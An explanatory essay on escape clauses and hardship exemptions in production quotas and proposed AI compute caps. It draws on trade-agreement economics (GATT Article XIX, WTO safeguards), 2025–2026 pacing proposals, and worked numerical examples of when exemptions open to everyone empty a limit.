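# Escape Clauses and Hardship Exemptions in Production Quotas and Compute Caps

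## What are production quotas, compute caps and escape clauses?

A production quota is a legal limit on how much a party may produce in a period, usually its share of a fixed total. Governments and international bodies have set quotas on steel, crude oil, farm products, whales and ozone-depleting chemicals, for purposes ranging from supporting prices to protecting species. A compute cap similarly limits the computation that developers may use to train or develop AI systems. So far, such caps are mainly proposals. Researchers drafted several in 2025, and in 2026 the question of slowing AI down reached the White House.

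Most regimes of this kind also contain an escape clause, which lets a party lawfully exceed or suspend its limit under stated conditions. For example, a steelworks may argue that its quota will bankrupt it, or a laboratory may argue that it needs a restricted chemical for its experiments.

### A quota in miniature

Suppose a government wants to limit production of a chemical to 100 tonnes a year, and four firms make it. The government gives them shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 tonnes, roughly in line with what each made before. Each firm earns 300 euros on a tonne and owes a fine of 500 euros on every tonne above its share, so it loses 200 euros on each excess tonne that inspectors catch. If inspectors catch more than three in five excess tonnes, overproducing loses money on average, and total production stays within 100 tonnes.

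An escape clause acts on the fine. A firm with an exemption makes its extra tonnes, sells them and owes nothing.

### What a compute cap counts

Engineers measure a training run, the long calculation in which a model learns from data, by its total number of arithmetic operations, called FLOPs. People write these large totals as powers of ten, such as 10²⁴, which is a one followed by 24 zeros. An H100, the Nvidia chip that policy papers often use as a yardstick, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a thousand H100s running at full speed would take about twelve days to perform 10²⁴ operations.

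Sastry, Heim and Belfield (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that regulating compute is more effective than regulating data or algorithms, the other main inputs to AI. Chips are physical objects, and very few firms can make the advanced ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and that only ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines needed to print them.

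A compute cap usually applies to a single training run, so that nobody may train a model with more than a set number of FLOP. A yearly cap on each developer's total would let it divide that compute among its runs as it likes, which is much closer to a production quota. A cap can also restrict capacity by limiting either the number of chips or the maximum speed of one cluster, in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A regulator could instead limit only the share of a developer's compute that goes to research, so that most of its chips serve customers and fewer build the next model.

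Under a per-run limit, a developer can train a model up to the ceiling and then improve it in a separate, smaller run, a step known as post-training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), therefore sets a separate, lower limit for post-training. A limit on the research share requires inspectors to tell research from ordinary service. Monitoring under the draft treaty would require part of that skill too, because it starts by establishing whether chips are running existing models or training new ones.

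Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found numerical thresholds in four, all from 2025. The four are the draft treaty, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues. The table separates the threshold above which the drafters would prohibit an activity from the lower threshold above which a developer would need a licence or have to accept monitoring.

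| Proposal | Prohibited above | Licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP of training; 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10²⁵ FLOP; 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (licence) |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP of training; 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10²⁵ FLOP; 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (licence) |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP of training; 10²³ FLOP of post-training | 10²² FLOP; 16 H100-equivalents (monitoring) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP of training | no level given |

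The strictest prohibition has a threshold a thousand times lower than the loosest. Some existing models already exceed it. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Their treaty would leave current AI applications in use but stop new training runs of that size.

The speed limits also make the training limit harder to break undetected. A cluster running at Miotti's maximum of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s would need about three years to perform 10²⁷ operations, so a developer trying to exceed the training limit would have to continue for a long time in view of the inspectors. At Aguirre's maximum, the same run would take about four months.

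An escape clause allows a developer to exceed its limit, so the licences in the right-hand column don't count as escape clauses. A developer that trains at 10²⁶ FLOP with a licence from Miotti's regulator is still within its limit. Training at 10²⁸ FLOP would exceed that limit, and special permission to do so would be an escape clause.

Compute also differs from steel in that a FLOP yields more capability as algorithms improve. A fixed compute cap therefore loosens each year, even if nobody gets relief from it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a threshold has to come down over time to keep covering the same dangers.

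### The pacing debate of 2026

No general compute cap is in force as of December 2026. The current debate is about pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development of more capable AI through compute limits or other rules.

The most detailed plan is *AI 2040*, published in July by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. It recommends, rather than forecasts, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments would move nearly all AI chips into licensed data centres open to each other's auditors. They would then use their control of the chips to enforce a ceiling on what AI systems can do, which they would raise together at the same rate.

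On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies made a much smaller request in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for a slowdown. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down, as Nolan (2026) stressed in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The obstacle they faced was competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which each company does better by racing whatever the others do, although all would prefer that everyone slowed. The textbook remedy is a limit that binds every company at once, but how much each company benefits depends on whether the others comply.

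The requests grew firmer in September. On 4 September, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the laboratories to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Outside evaluators would work inside each company with employee-level access, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He committed Anthropic to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. He also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and he proposed no figure in FLOP.

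Agreements among companies run into antitrust law because, to a competition lawyer, a private compute cap looks much like a cartel's production quota. Lawyers at Holland & Knight, an American law firm, warn that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a restriction of output among competitors. The kind of coordination Amodei has in mind might limit training compute, the structure of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. If a judge saw this as simply an agreement to produce less, the companies' safety motives would probably not save it. Amodei himself wrote that some forms of coordination would need government support.

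On 29 September President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to run internal controls on their frontier models during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent external auditor, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the whole process. They also agreed to meet regularly to discuss standards.

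None of those commitments concerns the amount of compute. A signatory can train a model of any size and still comply with the accord, provided the controls are running. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) found no penalties or enforcement mechanism in the text, and nothing on who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Earlier the same day he had promised that the US government would not limit AI development, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

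There were two legislative proposals by the end of November. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines legislation that includes speed limits on AI that builds its own successors, though he still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". One version of the speed limit would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop the next one. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes a stricter bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which would ban superintelligence. Congress has passed neither proposal, so predictions about how exemptions from a compute cap would work must rely on draft texts and experience with older quotas.

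### Ways out of a limit

Parties can get out from under a limit lawfully in six main ways.

- *Hardship exemption*: the authority grants relief because the limit hurts the party that asks for it.
- *Purpose exemption*: the authority grants relief because of what the output is for, such as research or safety.
- *Exemption by size*: the rules leave small producers, or small amounts, outside the limit from the start.
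- *General suspension*: the authority lifts the limit for everyone, typically after a common shock, an event that hurts all the regulated parties at once.
- *Paid release*: a party buys the right to exceed its limit, from the authority or from another party.
- *Withdrawal*: a party leaves the regime altogether.

AI policy already offers examples of several kinds of escape clause. Scher and colleagues exempt by size. A training run below 10²² FLOP needs no approval, and anyone may keep up to 16 H100-equivalents, worth about half a million dollars in 2025, outside a monitored site. Anthropic has a small exemption by purpose. It bars a newly trained frontier model from research on future models for 14 days but exempts safety work, according to Amodei's November essay, as cited in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The AI Futures Project's plan includes paid release. Nations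 would limit the growth of computing through cap-and-trade, a system of tradable allowances under a fixed total, according to the interview summary by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). For withdrawal, Astral Codex Ten recalls New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, which was suspended in 2023 amid tensions over Ukraine and expired in 2026.

Hardship and purpose exemptions cause most of the problems because an official has to judge the claim. An inspector can measure a firm's size, and a firm that can pay to exceed its limit decides for itself whether the extra output is worth the price. But an applicant knows more than the official about whether it is suffering hardship or whether its experiment is about safety, and it has an incentive to slant its answer.

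Each type of exemption on the list can be open or closed. An open exemption adds its output to the regime's total, while a closed one takes its output from a fixed total, so other parties get less. In the four-firm example, the firm with 20 tonnes might win hardship relief for 4 more. If the exemption is open, the other three keep their 40, 30 and 10 tonnes, and the country produces 104. If it is closed, production stays at 100 and each of the others gives up a twentieth of its share, which leaves them with 38, 28.5 and 9.5 tonnes. The open exemption harms whatever the quota was meant to protect, whereas the closed one harms competitors, who then have a motive to contest a weak claim. Paid release can take either form. A firm that buys allowances from a rival leaves the total unchanged, but one that pays the government a fee for extra tonnes raises it.

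A compute cap that limits only the size of each training run does not limit the number of runs, so it sets no total from which an exempted run could be deducted. Every exemption from such a cap is therefore open. A closed exemption needs a budget, such as a yearly allowance for each developer, an allotment for each country, or a limit on the number of chips that factories may make. Koopmanschap and Barten found the last of these in the proposals of Scher and colleagues and of Al Ramiah and colleagues.

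In the miniature example, only one firm asked for relief, but all four could have claimed the same hardship, because a quota that holds a firm below the output it wants costs it money. An exemption for safety research can be just as widely available, since any company that trains frontier models can point to some safety research. Regimes with broad escape clauses have existed for decades, and some of them did restrain production. That is evidence against the collapse argument, which holds that an exemption every party can claim leaves nothing of the limit. If that argument were right, writing "hardship" or "safety research" into a quota or compute cap as a ground for exemption would repeal it. It remains to explain what happens to a limit when every party may claim an exemption.

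## Why not have a limit with no exceptions?

Governments that negotiate trade agreements have mostly declined to write limits without exceptions, even though broad exceptions can threaten a limit. Scholars have worked out the reasons in more detail for trade than for any production quota. Trade agreements cap tariffs (taxes on imports) rather than output, but the incentives are similar because each country would like to exceed its own cap and loses when the others exceed theirs.

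The best-known escape clause in trade is Article XIX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty whose rules the World Trade Organization (WTO) took over in 1995. Under the text in the WTO's *Analytical Index of the GATT*, a government may restore protection for an industry if "unforeseen developments" and its own tariff concessions increase imports enough to cause or threaten "serious injury" to domestic producers. The protection may go only as far and last only as long as the injury requires. Such protection, which trade lawyers call a safeguard, is a hardship exemption that any country with a struggling industry can try to claim.

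### How a rigid agreement breaks

*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) explains the clause with a model of two governments that set tariffs in each period. In any single period they face the same prisoner's dilemma as the AI companies, and if both raise tariffs, the result is a tariff war. No court or police force can make them comply, so they keep tariffs low only because a government that cheats today faces high tariffs in every later period.

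Whether that threat is enough depends on how much a government cares about the future. B is its gain from cheating this period, and G is the benefit per period of mutual restraint over a tariff war. The discount factor, δ, measures the government's patience. At δ = 0.9, it values a benefit next period at nine tenths of the same benefit today. Cheating forfeits G in every later period, a loss worth δG/(1 − δ) today. If G is 1 and δ is 0.9, the loss is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 and so on, which adds up to 9, so the government cheats whenever B is greater than 9.

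B changes with domestic politics. A fall in world prices or a new technology may ruin an industry, or a political realignment may make that industry's voters decisive. Negotiators cannot predict these shocks. Sooner or later one of them pushes B above 9, and the government breaks an agreement it would have kept in a normal year. A permanent tariff war follows, because only the threat of one had made both sides comply.

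An escape clause adds another choice. The government may exceed its limit for one period, pay a penalty that the parties fixed in advance, and go back to compliance without suffering retaliation. Rosendorff and Milner call the penalty k, and they call the highest penalty that a government would pay rather than leave for good K. The government then does one of the following:

- it complies if B is less than k;
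- it pays and escapes if B is at least k, and k is no more than K;
- it breaks away if B and k are both greater than K.

The partner accepts the escape because it may want to use the clause itself one day. Nobody has to collect the penalty by force, because a government that escaped without paying would be cheating and would set off the tariff war it was trying to avoid. An international body only has to check that the government paid and inform the other members.

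### Neither too cheap nor too dear

Suppose a party's gain from exceeding its limit in each period is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 10, and staying in the regime is worth 9 to it.

| Price of escape | Periods in which the party escapes | Periods in which it breaks away |
|---|---|---|
| No clause | none | 10% |
| 2 | 80% | none |
| 7 | 30% | none |
| Above 9 | none | 10% |

Without an escape clause, a party with a 10 percent risk of leaving in each period has a slightly less than even chance of still being a member after seven periods.

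At a price of 7, a party with a gain of 9.5 would come out ahead by 0.5 if it left and by 2.5 if it paid, so it pays. The regime survives every shock, and the party keeps to its limit in 70 percent of periods. At a price of 2, the regime also survives, but the party keeps to its limit in only 20 percent of periods. A price above 9 has the same effect as having no clause, because a party under heavy pressure does better by leaving than by paying.

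In Rosendorff and Milner's model, governments negotiate the price of using the escape clause before either knows what shocks it will face. Identical governments choose the price that makes the regime most valuable to both, up to the ceiling K. Real governments would disagree, because those easily captured by their industries would want a low price and those able to absorb shocks would want a high one. Once the price is set, a government can pay it to be released from the limit, much as with a price ceiling in emissions trading.

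The example leaves out the effect of escapes on other members. Rosendorff and Milner treat an escape as a defection that the partner tolerates: the partner suffers as much as it would from cheating, and it doesn't receive the penalty. Membership is therefore worth less than 9 when others escape, and its value falls as they escape more often. If it falls by half a point for every 10% of periods in which the partner escapes, membership is worth 7.5 at a price of 7, which is still enough to keep the party in, and only 5 at a price of 2. The highest workable price falls from 9 to 8. If membership lost value faster, claims could start to cause further claims.

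An escape clause can also help the parties reach an agreement. The longer an agreement will last, the harder each side bargains over its opening terms, because it will have to live with them. Each side has less at stake if it can later pay to get out of a term that has become unbearable. Rosendorff and Milner cite several scholars who believe that many countries would never have signed GATT without safeguards. If those scholars are right, the realistic choice was between a limit with an escape clause and no limit.

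Arms control fits the case for escape clauses less well. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, most of the SALT agreements on strategic weapons and the Intermediate-range Nuclear Forces Treaty had no clause allowing a temporary breach, although some allowed a party to withdraw after giving notice. Rosendorff and Milner suggest that arms treaties expose political leaders to fewer domestic shocks, which fits their theory but does not test it. Another explanation is that some breaches cannot be undone. A government can lower a tariff again after three years, but a country that has tested a new missile keeps what it learned. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, the harm from an escape ends with the period in which it is used. A compute cap would fall between trade and arms control, because AI companies face commercial shocks as steelmakers do, but an AI model trained under an exemption still exists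 after the exemption expires.

### When only the claimant knows the truth

In Rosendorff and Milner's model, a government can escape without giving a reason, as long as it pays. Article XIX does require a reason, so officials again have to judge claims from applicants who know more than they do. Bagwell and Staiger (2005), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, modeled what happens when only the government itself can observe how much political pressure it is under. They gave each government a normal tariff ceiling and a higher one for exceptional times, which it could use without paying anything. Every government that wants a tariff above the normal ceiling then reports exceptional pressure, so in effect only the higher ceiling applies. The clause is therefore worthless, because the governments could have done as well with one well-chosen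 ceiling.

This proves the argument that exemptions make a limit collapse, but only when firms lose nothing by claiming hardship and nobody can check their claims. Even then, only the normal ceiling collapses. In the four-firm example, suppose each firm could raise its output by a fifth simply by pleading hardship. All four would do so, and the country would produce 120 tonnes instead of 100. Output would still be capped, but at a higher level. An exemption removes the limit entirely only if it also has no ceiling of its own.

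Bagwell and Staiger then looked for ways to discourage false claims. One is to require a government that invokes the clause to charge exactly the higher tariff. A government under mild pressure would not want a tariff that high, so it would have no reason to exaggerate. Another is to require a payment to the trading partner. If the payment rises with the tariff in the right way and governments are patient enough, each government chooses the tariff that is best for both countries together.

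Their most original suggestion concerns a waiting period like the WTO's. The WTO's Agreement on Safeguards, which took effect in 1995, lets a government keep a qualifying safeguard, a temporary restriction on imports, for up to three years without compensating anyone. After removing it, the government must wait as long as the safeguard lasted before using another to protect the same industry. This discourages governments from using a safeguard on a minor problem, because they couldn't use another if a serious problem arose during the wait.

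In the example above, suppose the clause is free but the party may not use it in two consecutive periods. With a discount factor of 0.9, the party does best to hold back whenever its gain is below about 2.5, just as it would if each use required a payment of 2.5. It escapes in roughly 43 percent of periods, compared with 75 percent if it had to make that payment but could escape without waiting. But if a gain above 9 arrives during the wait, the party has no lawful way to escape and breaks away, which happens in about 4 percent of periods. A waiting period therefore brings back some of the rigidity that the clause was meant to remove.

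Bagwell and Staiger (2004, working-paper version with full proofs) show that a waiting period can leave governments better off than the best single ceiling. The result holds when governments are patient, all levels of pressure are about equally likely, and the higher ceiling is only slightly above the normal one. It therefore supports a modest extra allowance with a waiting period, but has little bearing on large exemptions.

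### Paying for proof

Partners can sometimes find out whether a claim is true. In *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements*, Beshkar and Bond (2017) rule out payments between governments and assume instead that a costly investigation can reveal how much pressure a government is under. A government can set any tariff up to its cap without explanation. To go above the cap, it must bear the cost of an investigation. It then gets the tariff that is best for both countries together, given the pressure the investigation finds. That tariff is usually lower than the one it would have picked for itself.

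When a country's problem is small, the tariff that is best for the two countries together is close to the cap, so an investigation isn't worth its cost. The best agreement therefore excludes every claim below a certain threshold. Some of the excluded governments would have paid for an investigation, because they count their own benefit and ignore the harm to their partner. Beshkar and Bond compare this threshold to the WTO's requirement that injury be "serious."

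Their result on the cost of proof is the most relevant to quotas. When proof is expensive, negotiators have to set the cap high enough to leave room for ordinary shocks, and governments will use some of that room even in years without a shock. Negotiators can set a strict cap if proof is cheap, because they can grant exceptions in the rare severe cases. A regulator that invests in checking claims can therefore set a tighter limit than one that has to take claims on trust.

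Beshkar and Bond expected to find strict caps and more frequent escapes where a country buys enough of a product to move its world price, because its tariffs then do the most damage abroad. WTO data support this. The estimated chance that a country had ever adopted a safeguard on a product was 0.05 percent where its share of world imports was very small and 1 percent where its share was very large. The model's weak point is its assumption that an investigation, once paid for, finds the truth. Officials can count lost sales and closed factories fairly easily, but they have a harder time establishing that imports caused them.

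### Payment or scrutiny?

GATT originally relied on compensation to restrain abuse of its escape clause. A government that protected its shoemakers had to compensate the countries that sold it shoes, typically by lowering another tariff, or accept equivalent retaliation. Maggi and Staiger (2011), in *Optimal Design of Trade Agreements in the Presence of Renegotiation*, point to evidence that compensation and retaliation have become less common over time. They cite several scholars, including the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc, on a wider shift away from letting governments escape in exchange for compensation. Pelc's later book, *Making and Bending International Rules* (2016), traces how the design of the safeguard changed. If compensation is no longer the main restraint on abuse, something else must be, and the obvious candidate is scrutiny of governments' reasons for seeking an exemption.

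Compensation for breaking a trade commitment is also wasteful, because governments don't pay it in cash. Instead, the injured country usually retaliates by raising its own tariffs, which harms its own consumers. Maggi and Staiger cite an estimate that special import protection cost American consumers over six times a manufacturing worker's annual pay for each job it saved. When compensation is this wasteful, a right to break a commitment and compensate the injured country is best in their model only where the parties are very uncertain about the future benefits of free trade. Even then, the best amount of compensation is less than the full harm.

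Figures from the GATT years seem at first to show that compensation matters. According to Rosendorff and Milner, governments invoked Article XIX only 150 times between 1950 and 1994, but used antidumping duties more than 2,000 times after 1970. These duties are extra tariffs on goods that foreign firms allegedly sell at unfairly low prices, and they require no compensation. Governments also pressed exporting countries into "voluntary" export restraints, under which exporters shipped less but earned more on each item. These restraints also spared the importing government from compensation and retaliation, though its consumers paid higher prices.

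GATT's safeguards required proof of "serious injury", which Rosendorff and Milner note was the most demanding standard among the agreement's escape routes. Between 1975 and 1990 there were 92 cases under the US safeguard law, and 13 industries obtained protection. Rosendorff and Milner believe that presidents refused relief because compensation and retaliation would have been expensive. But the law also required an independent commission to find injury before the president could act, so some of the claims may have been weak.

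The 1995 reform comes closer to separating the two explanations. Negotiators wanted governments to use safeguards more and the alternatives less, so they banned voluntary export restraints and dropped the compensation requirement for a safeguard's first three years. They kept the injury test and gave the WTO a dispute process that *Trade Skirmishes and Safeguards* (Beshkar 2009) likens to a court of law. If compensation had been the main deterrent, safeguards should have become much more common.

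Safeguards were unpopular at first under the WTO, even though many of the new rules, including the reduction in compensation, seemed to make them more attractive, as Bown (2002) noted in *Why are safeguards under the WTO so unpopular?* According to Bown and Crowley (2005), Australia, the European Economic Community and Canada, the heaviest users under GATT, had together introduced 86 safeguards by 1994. At their average rate they would have added about a dozen more by 2001, but they added none. Over the same period, the United States introduced five, and India, which had never used Article XIX, introduced six.

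Safeguard use later increased. Beshkar and Bond's data for 1996 to 2009 contain 226 safeguard cases, of which 96 ended in protection. That is about seven cases of protection a year, roughly double the GATT average, although the WTO had many more members than GATT had for most of its existence. More than half of the cases produced no lasting measure, which suggests that investigations screened out some claims.

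On balance, this record suggests that compensation was not the main restraint on safeguards, because they stayed uncommon even after governments could use them for three years without paying it. The record doesn't show that scrutiny alone is enough, because the 1995 reform also introduced the waiting period, which is a burden too. Antidumping cases also involve investigations, yet governments brought thousands of them, so a test restrains claims only if it is hard to pass. Rosendorff and Milner's broader claim, that governments use an escape clause less when using it is more burdensome, still holds if the burden includes gathering evidence, defending it before other members and giving up the next safeguard.

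The strongest evidence on the collapse argument is how rarely governments used a clause that was open to all of them. Beshkar and Bond found that governments had adopted safeguards in 681 of some 416,000 combinations of country and product, or 0.16 percent. But governments also had easier options. They could bring an antidumping case, and in 54 percent of those combinations the tariff was below the cap, so they could raise it without permission. A production quota or compute cap that binds every party and has a single escape clause would offer neither option, so every party in difficulty would have to apply under that clause.

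## When does an exemption open to everyone empty the limit?

The collapse argument sounds like a single step from "everyone can claim" to "nothing is left of the limit". It actually needs five premises:

1. Every party may apply for the exemption.
2. Most parties can meet the test for it.
3. Claiming costs little.
4. Nobody can refuse the claims.
5. Exempted output adds to the regime's total.

When all five hold, the limit stops restricting total output. Suppose ten producers would each make 100 tonnes a year without a quota, and a quota limits each to 70. Together they make 700 tonnes instead of 1,000. If two of them obtain open exemptions, the total rises to 760. If all ten do, it rises to 1,000, the same as with no quota.

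An exemption that every party may apply for does not necessarily empty the limit, because applications can fail. Anyone accused of murder may plead self-defence, but the law against murder still has force because few of the accused can show that they were defending themselves. Finkelstein (2000), in *When the Rule Swallows the Exception*, observes that even the strictest prohibitions have a great many exceptions and still work as rules.

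The US Supreme Court heard a version of the collapse argument in 2006, when the government opposed letting a small church use a hallucinogenic tea in its services. The Court ruled for the church and compared the government to the bureaucrat who always answers, "If I make an exception for you, I'll have to make one for everybody." *Taking Accommodation Seriously*, by Garnett and Dunlap, opens its account of the case with that line.

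### Who can meet the test?

The wording of the hardship test largely determines how many producers qualify. If a producer only has to show that the quota reduces its income, all ten qualify, since all of them would rather make 100 tonnes. If it has to show that the quota will bankrupt it within the year, perhaps one or two qualify in an ordinary year.

A shock that hits all the producers at once can change that. A slump may push eight of the ten close to bankruptcy in the same month, and then even a strict test exempts most of them. But in a slump they also want to produce less. If each could sell only 80 tonnes, exempting all ten would raise the total to 800 tonnes, not 1,000. A jump in the price of fuel or ore is more dangerous to the limit, because it can ruin producers while demand for their product stays high.

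Producers can also arrange their affairs to qualify for an exemption. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes how a firm could exploit the exemption for scientific research in the European Union's AI Act by structuring its work as research. The firm could keep its results to itself and its best researchers away from competitors. Once it could afford to comply with the regulation, it could give up the exemption and sell the product. This is a prediction rather than an observed case, but it suggests that purpose exemptions are more open to abuse than hardship exemptions, since a firm can relabel a project far more easily than it can fake insolvency.

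### What a claim costs

The cost of claiming an exemption can deter false claims even when officials make mistakes. Suppose an exemption is worth 1,500 euros to each of the ten producers, and officials approve 90 percent of true hardship claims and 30 percent of false ones. A true claim is then worth 1,350 euros on average and a false one 450. If auditors, paperwork and delay cost an applicant 900 euros, only producers in real hardship will apply.

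If a claim costs only 100 euros, all ten producers apply. With two of them in real hardship, officials would approve about four claims on average, and the total would rise to roughly 826 tonnes, compared with 754 at the higher cost. So cheap claims significantly weaken the limit, but they don't empty it as long as officials reject most of the false ones.

The cost of claiming screens out false claims less well when officials are poor judges. If they approve 60 percent of true claims and 50 percent of false ones, the cost has to fall between 750 and 900 euros to deter false claims without deterring true ones, and a regulator would probably miss that range. With no test, a fee would admit whoever profits most from extra output, which is often a healthy firm.

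Drafters of a quota can also make a hardship exemption much harder to claim by requiring the producer to prove hardship rather than requiring an inspector to disprove it. Legislatures have the same choice in criminal law. As Finkelstein explains, they can write the absence of self-defence into the definition of murder or make self-defence a separate defence.

### Can anyone refuse?

Wording can take away an official's power to refuse. If the drafters wrote that the authority "shall" exempt any producer that shows a loss, an official who finds a loss must grant the exemption, whereas "may" would let the official refuse. European steelmakers argued in court over clauses of this kind in the 1980s.

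Discretion has its own danger. Finkelstein quotes the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer's view that adding an exception to a rule is no different from changing the rule. Schauer held that a rule may contain exceptions, but stops being a rule if whoever applies it can add new ones on the spot, based on everything that seems relevant. By that standard, a quota with a fixed hardship test is just a more complicated quota, but it becomes closer to a recommendation if an official may excuse anyone who seems deserving.

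In *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, Rizzo and Whitman describe a professor who allows make-up exams only with a doctor's note. A student whose great-aunt has died argues that the rule exists to excuse people with good reasons, and that a death in the family is one. The professor can answer that the rule also exists to limit the professor's own discretion. Making an exception whenever the rule's purpose seemed to call for one would mean deciding every case from scratch. Schauer's solution was to depart from a rule only when following it would be absurd, not whenever following it would fail to serve the rule's purpose.

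Finkelstein objects that Schauer's account leaves no room for real exceptions. In her view, an exception stands outside the rule and leaves it unchanged. A doctor who passes a "Do not enter" sign to treat a heart attack does not change the rule against entering. Under a quota, this disagreement matters most to the next producer to apply, who would face a looser limit if each exemption changed the rule but would otherwise have to prove their own emergency.

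Schauer also analyzed slippery slope arguments, and Mayo explains Schauer's terms in *The Role Of Slippery Slope Arguments In Public Policy Debates*. In such an argument, the decision at hand (the "instant case") is acceptable in itself but makes a later, unacceptable decision (the "danger case") more likely. Schauer distinguished this from the objection that the first decision is too broad because the reason for it already covers the bad cases. Mayo adds the question "what if everyone did that?", which is often an appeal to fairness rather than a forecast.

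People who say an exemption will swallow a quota may be objecting to its breadth, to the later exemptions it could lead to, or to its unfairness, and each objection needs different evidence. If the ground for relief is lost income, the objection is about breadth, and anyone can confirm it by reading the clause. If the ground is imminent bankruptcy and one producer qualifies, the objector has to explain how granting that exemption would lead to undeserved ones. The fairness objection needs no forecast. If one of ten producers limited to 70 tonnes each is allowed 30 more, the total rises by only about 4 percent, but the other nine can reasonably ask why they should carry the restraint alone.

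According to The Incidental Economist, a health-policy blog, Schauer thought people exaggerate slippery slopes and should have to support such claims with evidence. The blog's own example is that the US government could legally tax incomes at 100 percent but has no incentive to. The example is less reassuring for a quota, because every producer has an incentive to ask for more.

Precedent is one way an exemption could gradually widen. Rizzo and Whitman imagine cases on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the clearest case for granting a request. Their decision-makers treat two cases as alike if they are less than 0.1 apart. The decision-makers grant a request at 0.95, then one at 0.9 because it resembles the last, then one at 0.85. By the eighteenth case they are granting requests at 0.1. Each comparison is reasonable, but the small differences add up. A hardship authority could avoid this by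 comparing every applicant to a fixed threshold, such as a loss of half the applicant's usual profit, though the exact figure would be arbitrary.

A careful test can also be abandoned because it takes too much work to apply. Eugene Volokh, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes*, recalls that the US Supreme Court came within one vote of abolishing the obscenity exception to free speech, partly because the test seemed so hard to administer. An authority with hundreds of hardship applications and a small staff might start approving them by rule of thumb. Refusals would then become rare, even though nobody had decided to rule them out.

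### Where the extra output comes from

The last premise does not hold for a closed exemption, because the exempted producers' output comes out of the fixed total of 700 tonnes. The table compares the two kinds of exemption when each exempted producer makes 100 tonnes.

| Producers exempted | Total if exemptions are open | Left for each other producer if exemptions are closed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 70 |
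| 1 | 730 | 66.7 |
| 2 | 760 | 62.5 |
| 4 | 820 | 50 |
| 7 | 910 | 0 |
| 10 | 1,000 | not possible |

Closed exemptions protect the total however many producers claim them, but the burden on the other producers grows faster with each grant and soon becomes intolerable. The first exemption takes 3.3 tonnes from each of nine producers, while the seventh takes the last 25 tonnes from each of three. Long before then, the remaining producers would have applied for relief themselves, gone to court or left the regime.

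The authority could instead scale the exemptions back. If all ten producers qualify for extra output and the total stays at 700 tonnes, equal treatment gives each of them their original 70 tonnes, so the limit holds but the exemption has no effect.

### Claims that cause more claims

So far, each producer's case for relief has been independent of the others. But one producer's extra output can hurt its rivals and give them grounds to claim relief too. Adding prices and costs to the example with open exemptions shows how. Buyers pay 100 euros a tonne when total output is 700 tonnes, and the price falls by 3 euros for every additional 30 tonnes. Each producer has fixed costs of 3,500 euros, which come to 50 euros a tonne at an output of 70 tonnes and 35 at 100. At 70 tonnes, the least efficient producer needs a price of 101 euros to break even, the next needs 98, the next 95, and so on down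 to 74. The authority exempts any producer that is losing money.

At a price of 100, only the producer that needs 101 to break even is losing money. It wins an exemption and raises its output, and the price falls to 97. Now the producer that needs 98 is losing money, so it claims an exemption too, and the price falls to 94. This continues until all ten producers are exempt, total output reaches 1,000 tonnes, and the price is 70.

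Full output lowers each producer's break-even price by 15 euros, but the market price has fallen by 30. Six producers now lose money, compared with one at the start, and all ten are worse off than they were under the quota. This happened even though nobody lied and the authority applied its test correctly every time.

Rizzo and Whitman call this kind of process an incentive slope, because the first decision changes the incentives behind the next. The later applicants are in real hardship that the authority's earlier decisions helped to cause. This answers a common objection to slippery slope arguments, that officials can simply refuse when a bad case arrives.

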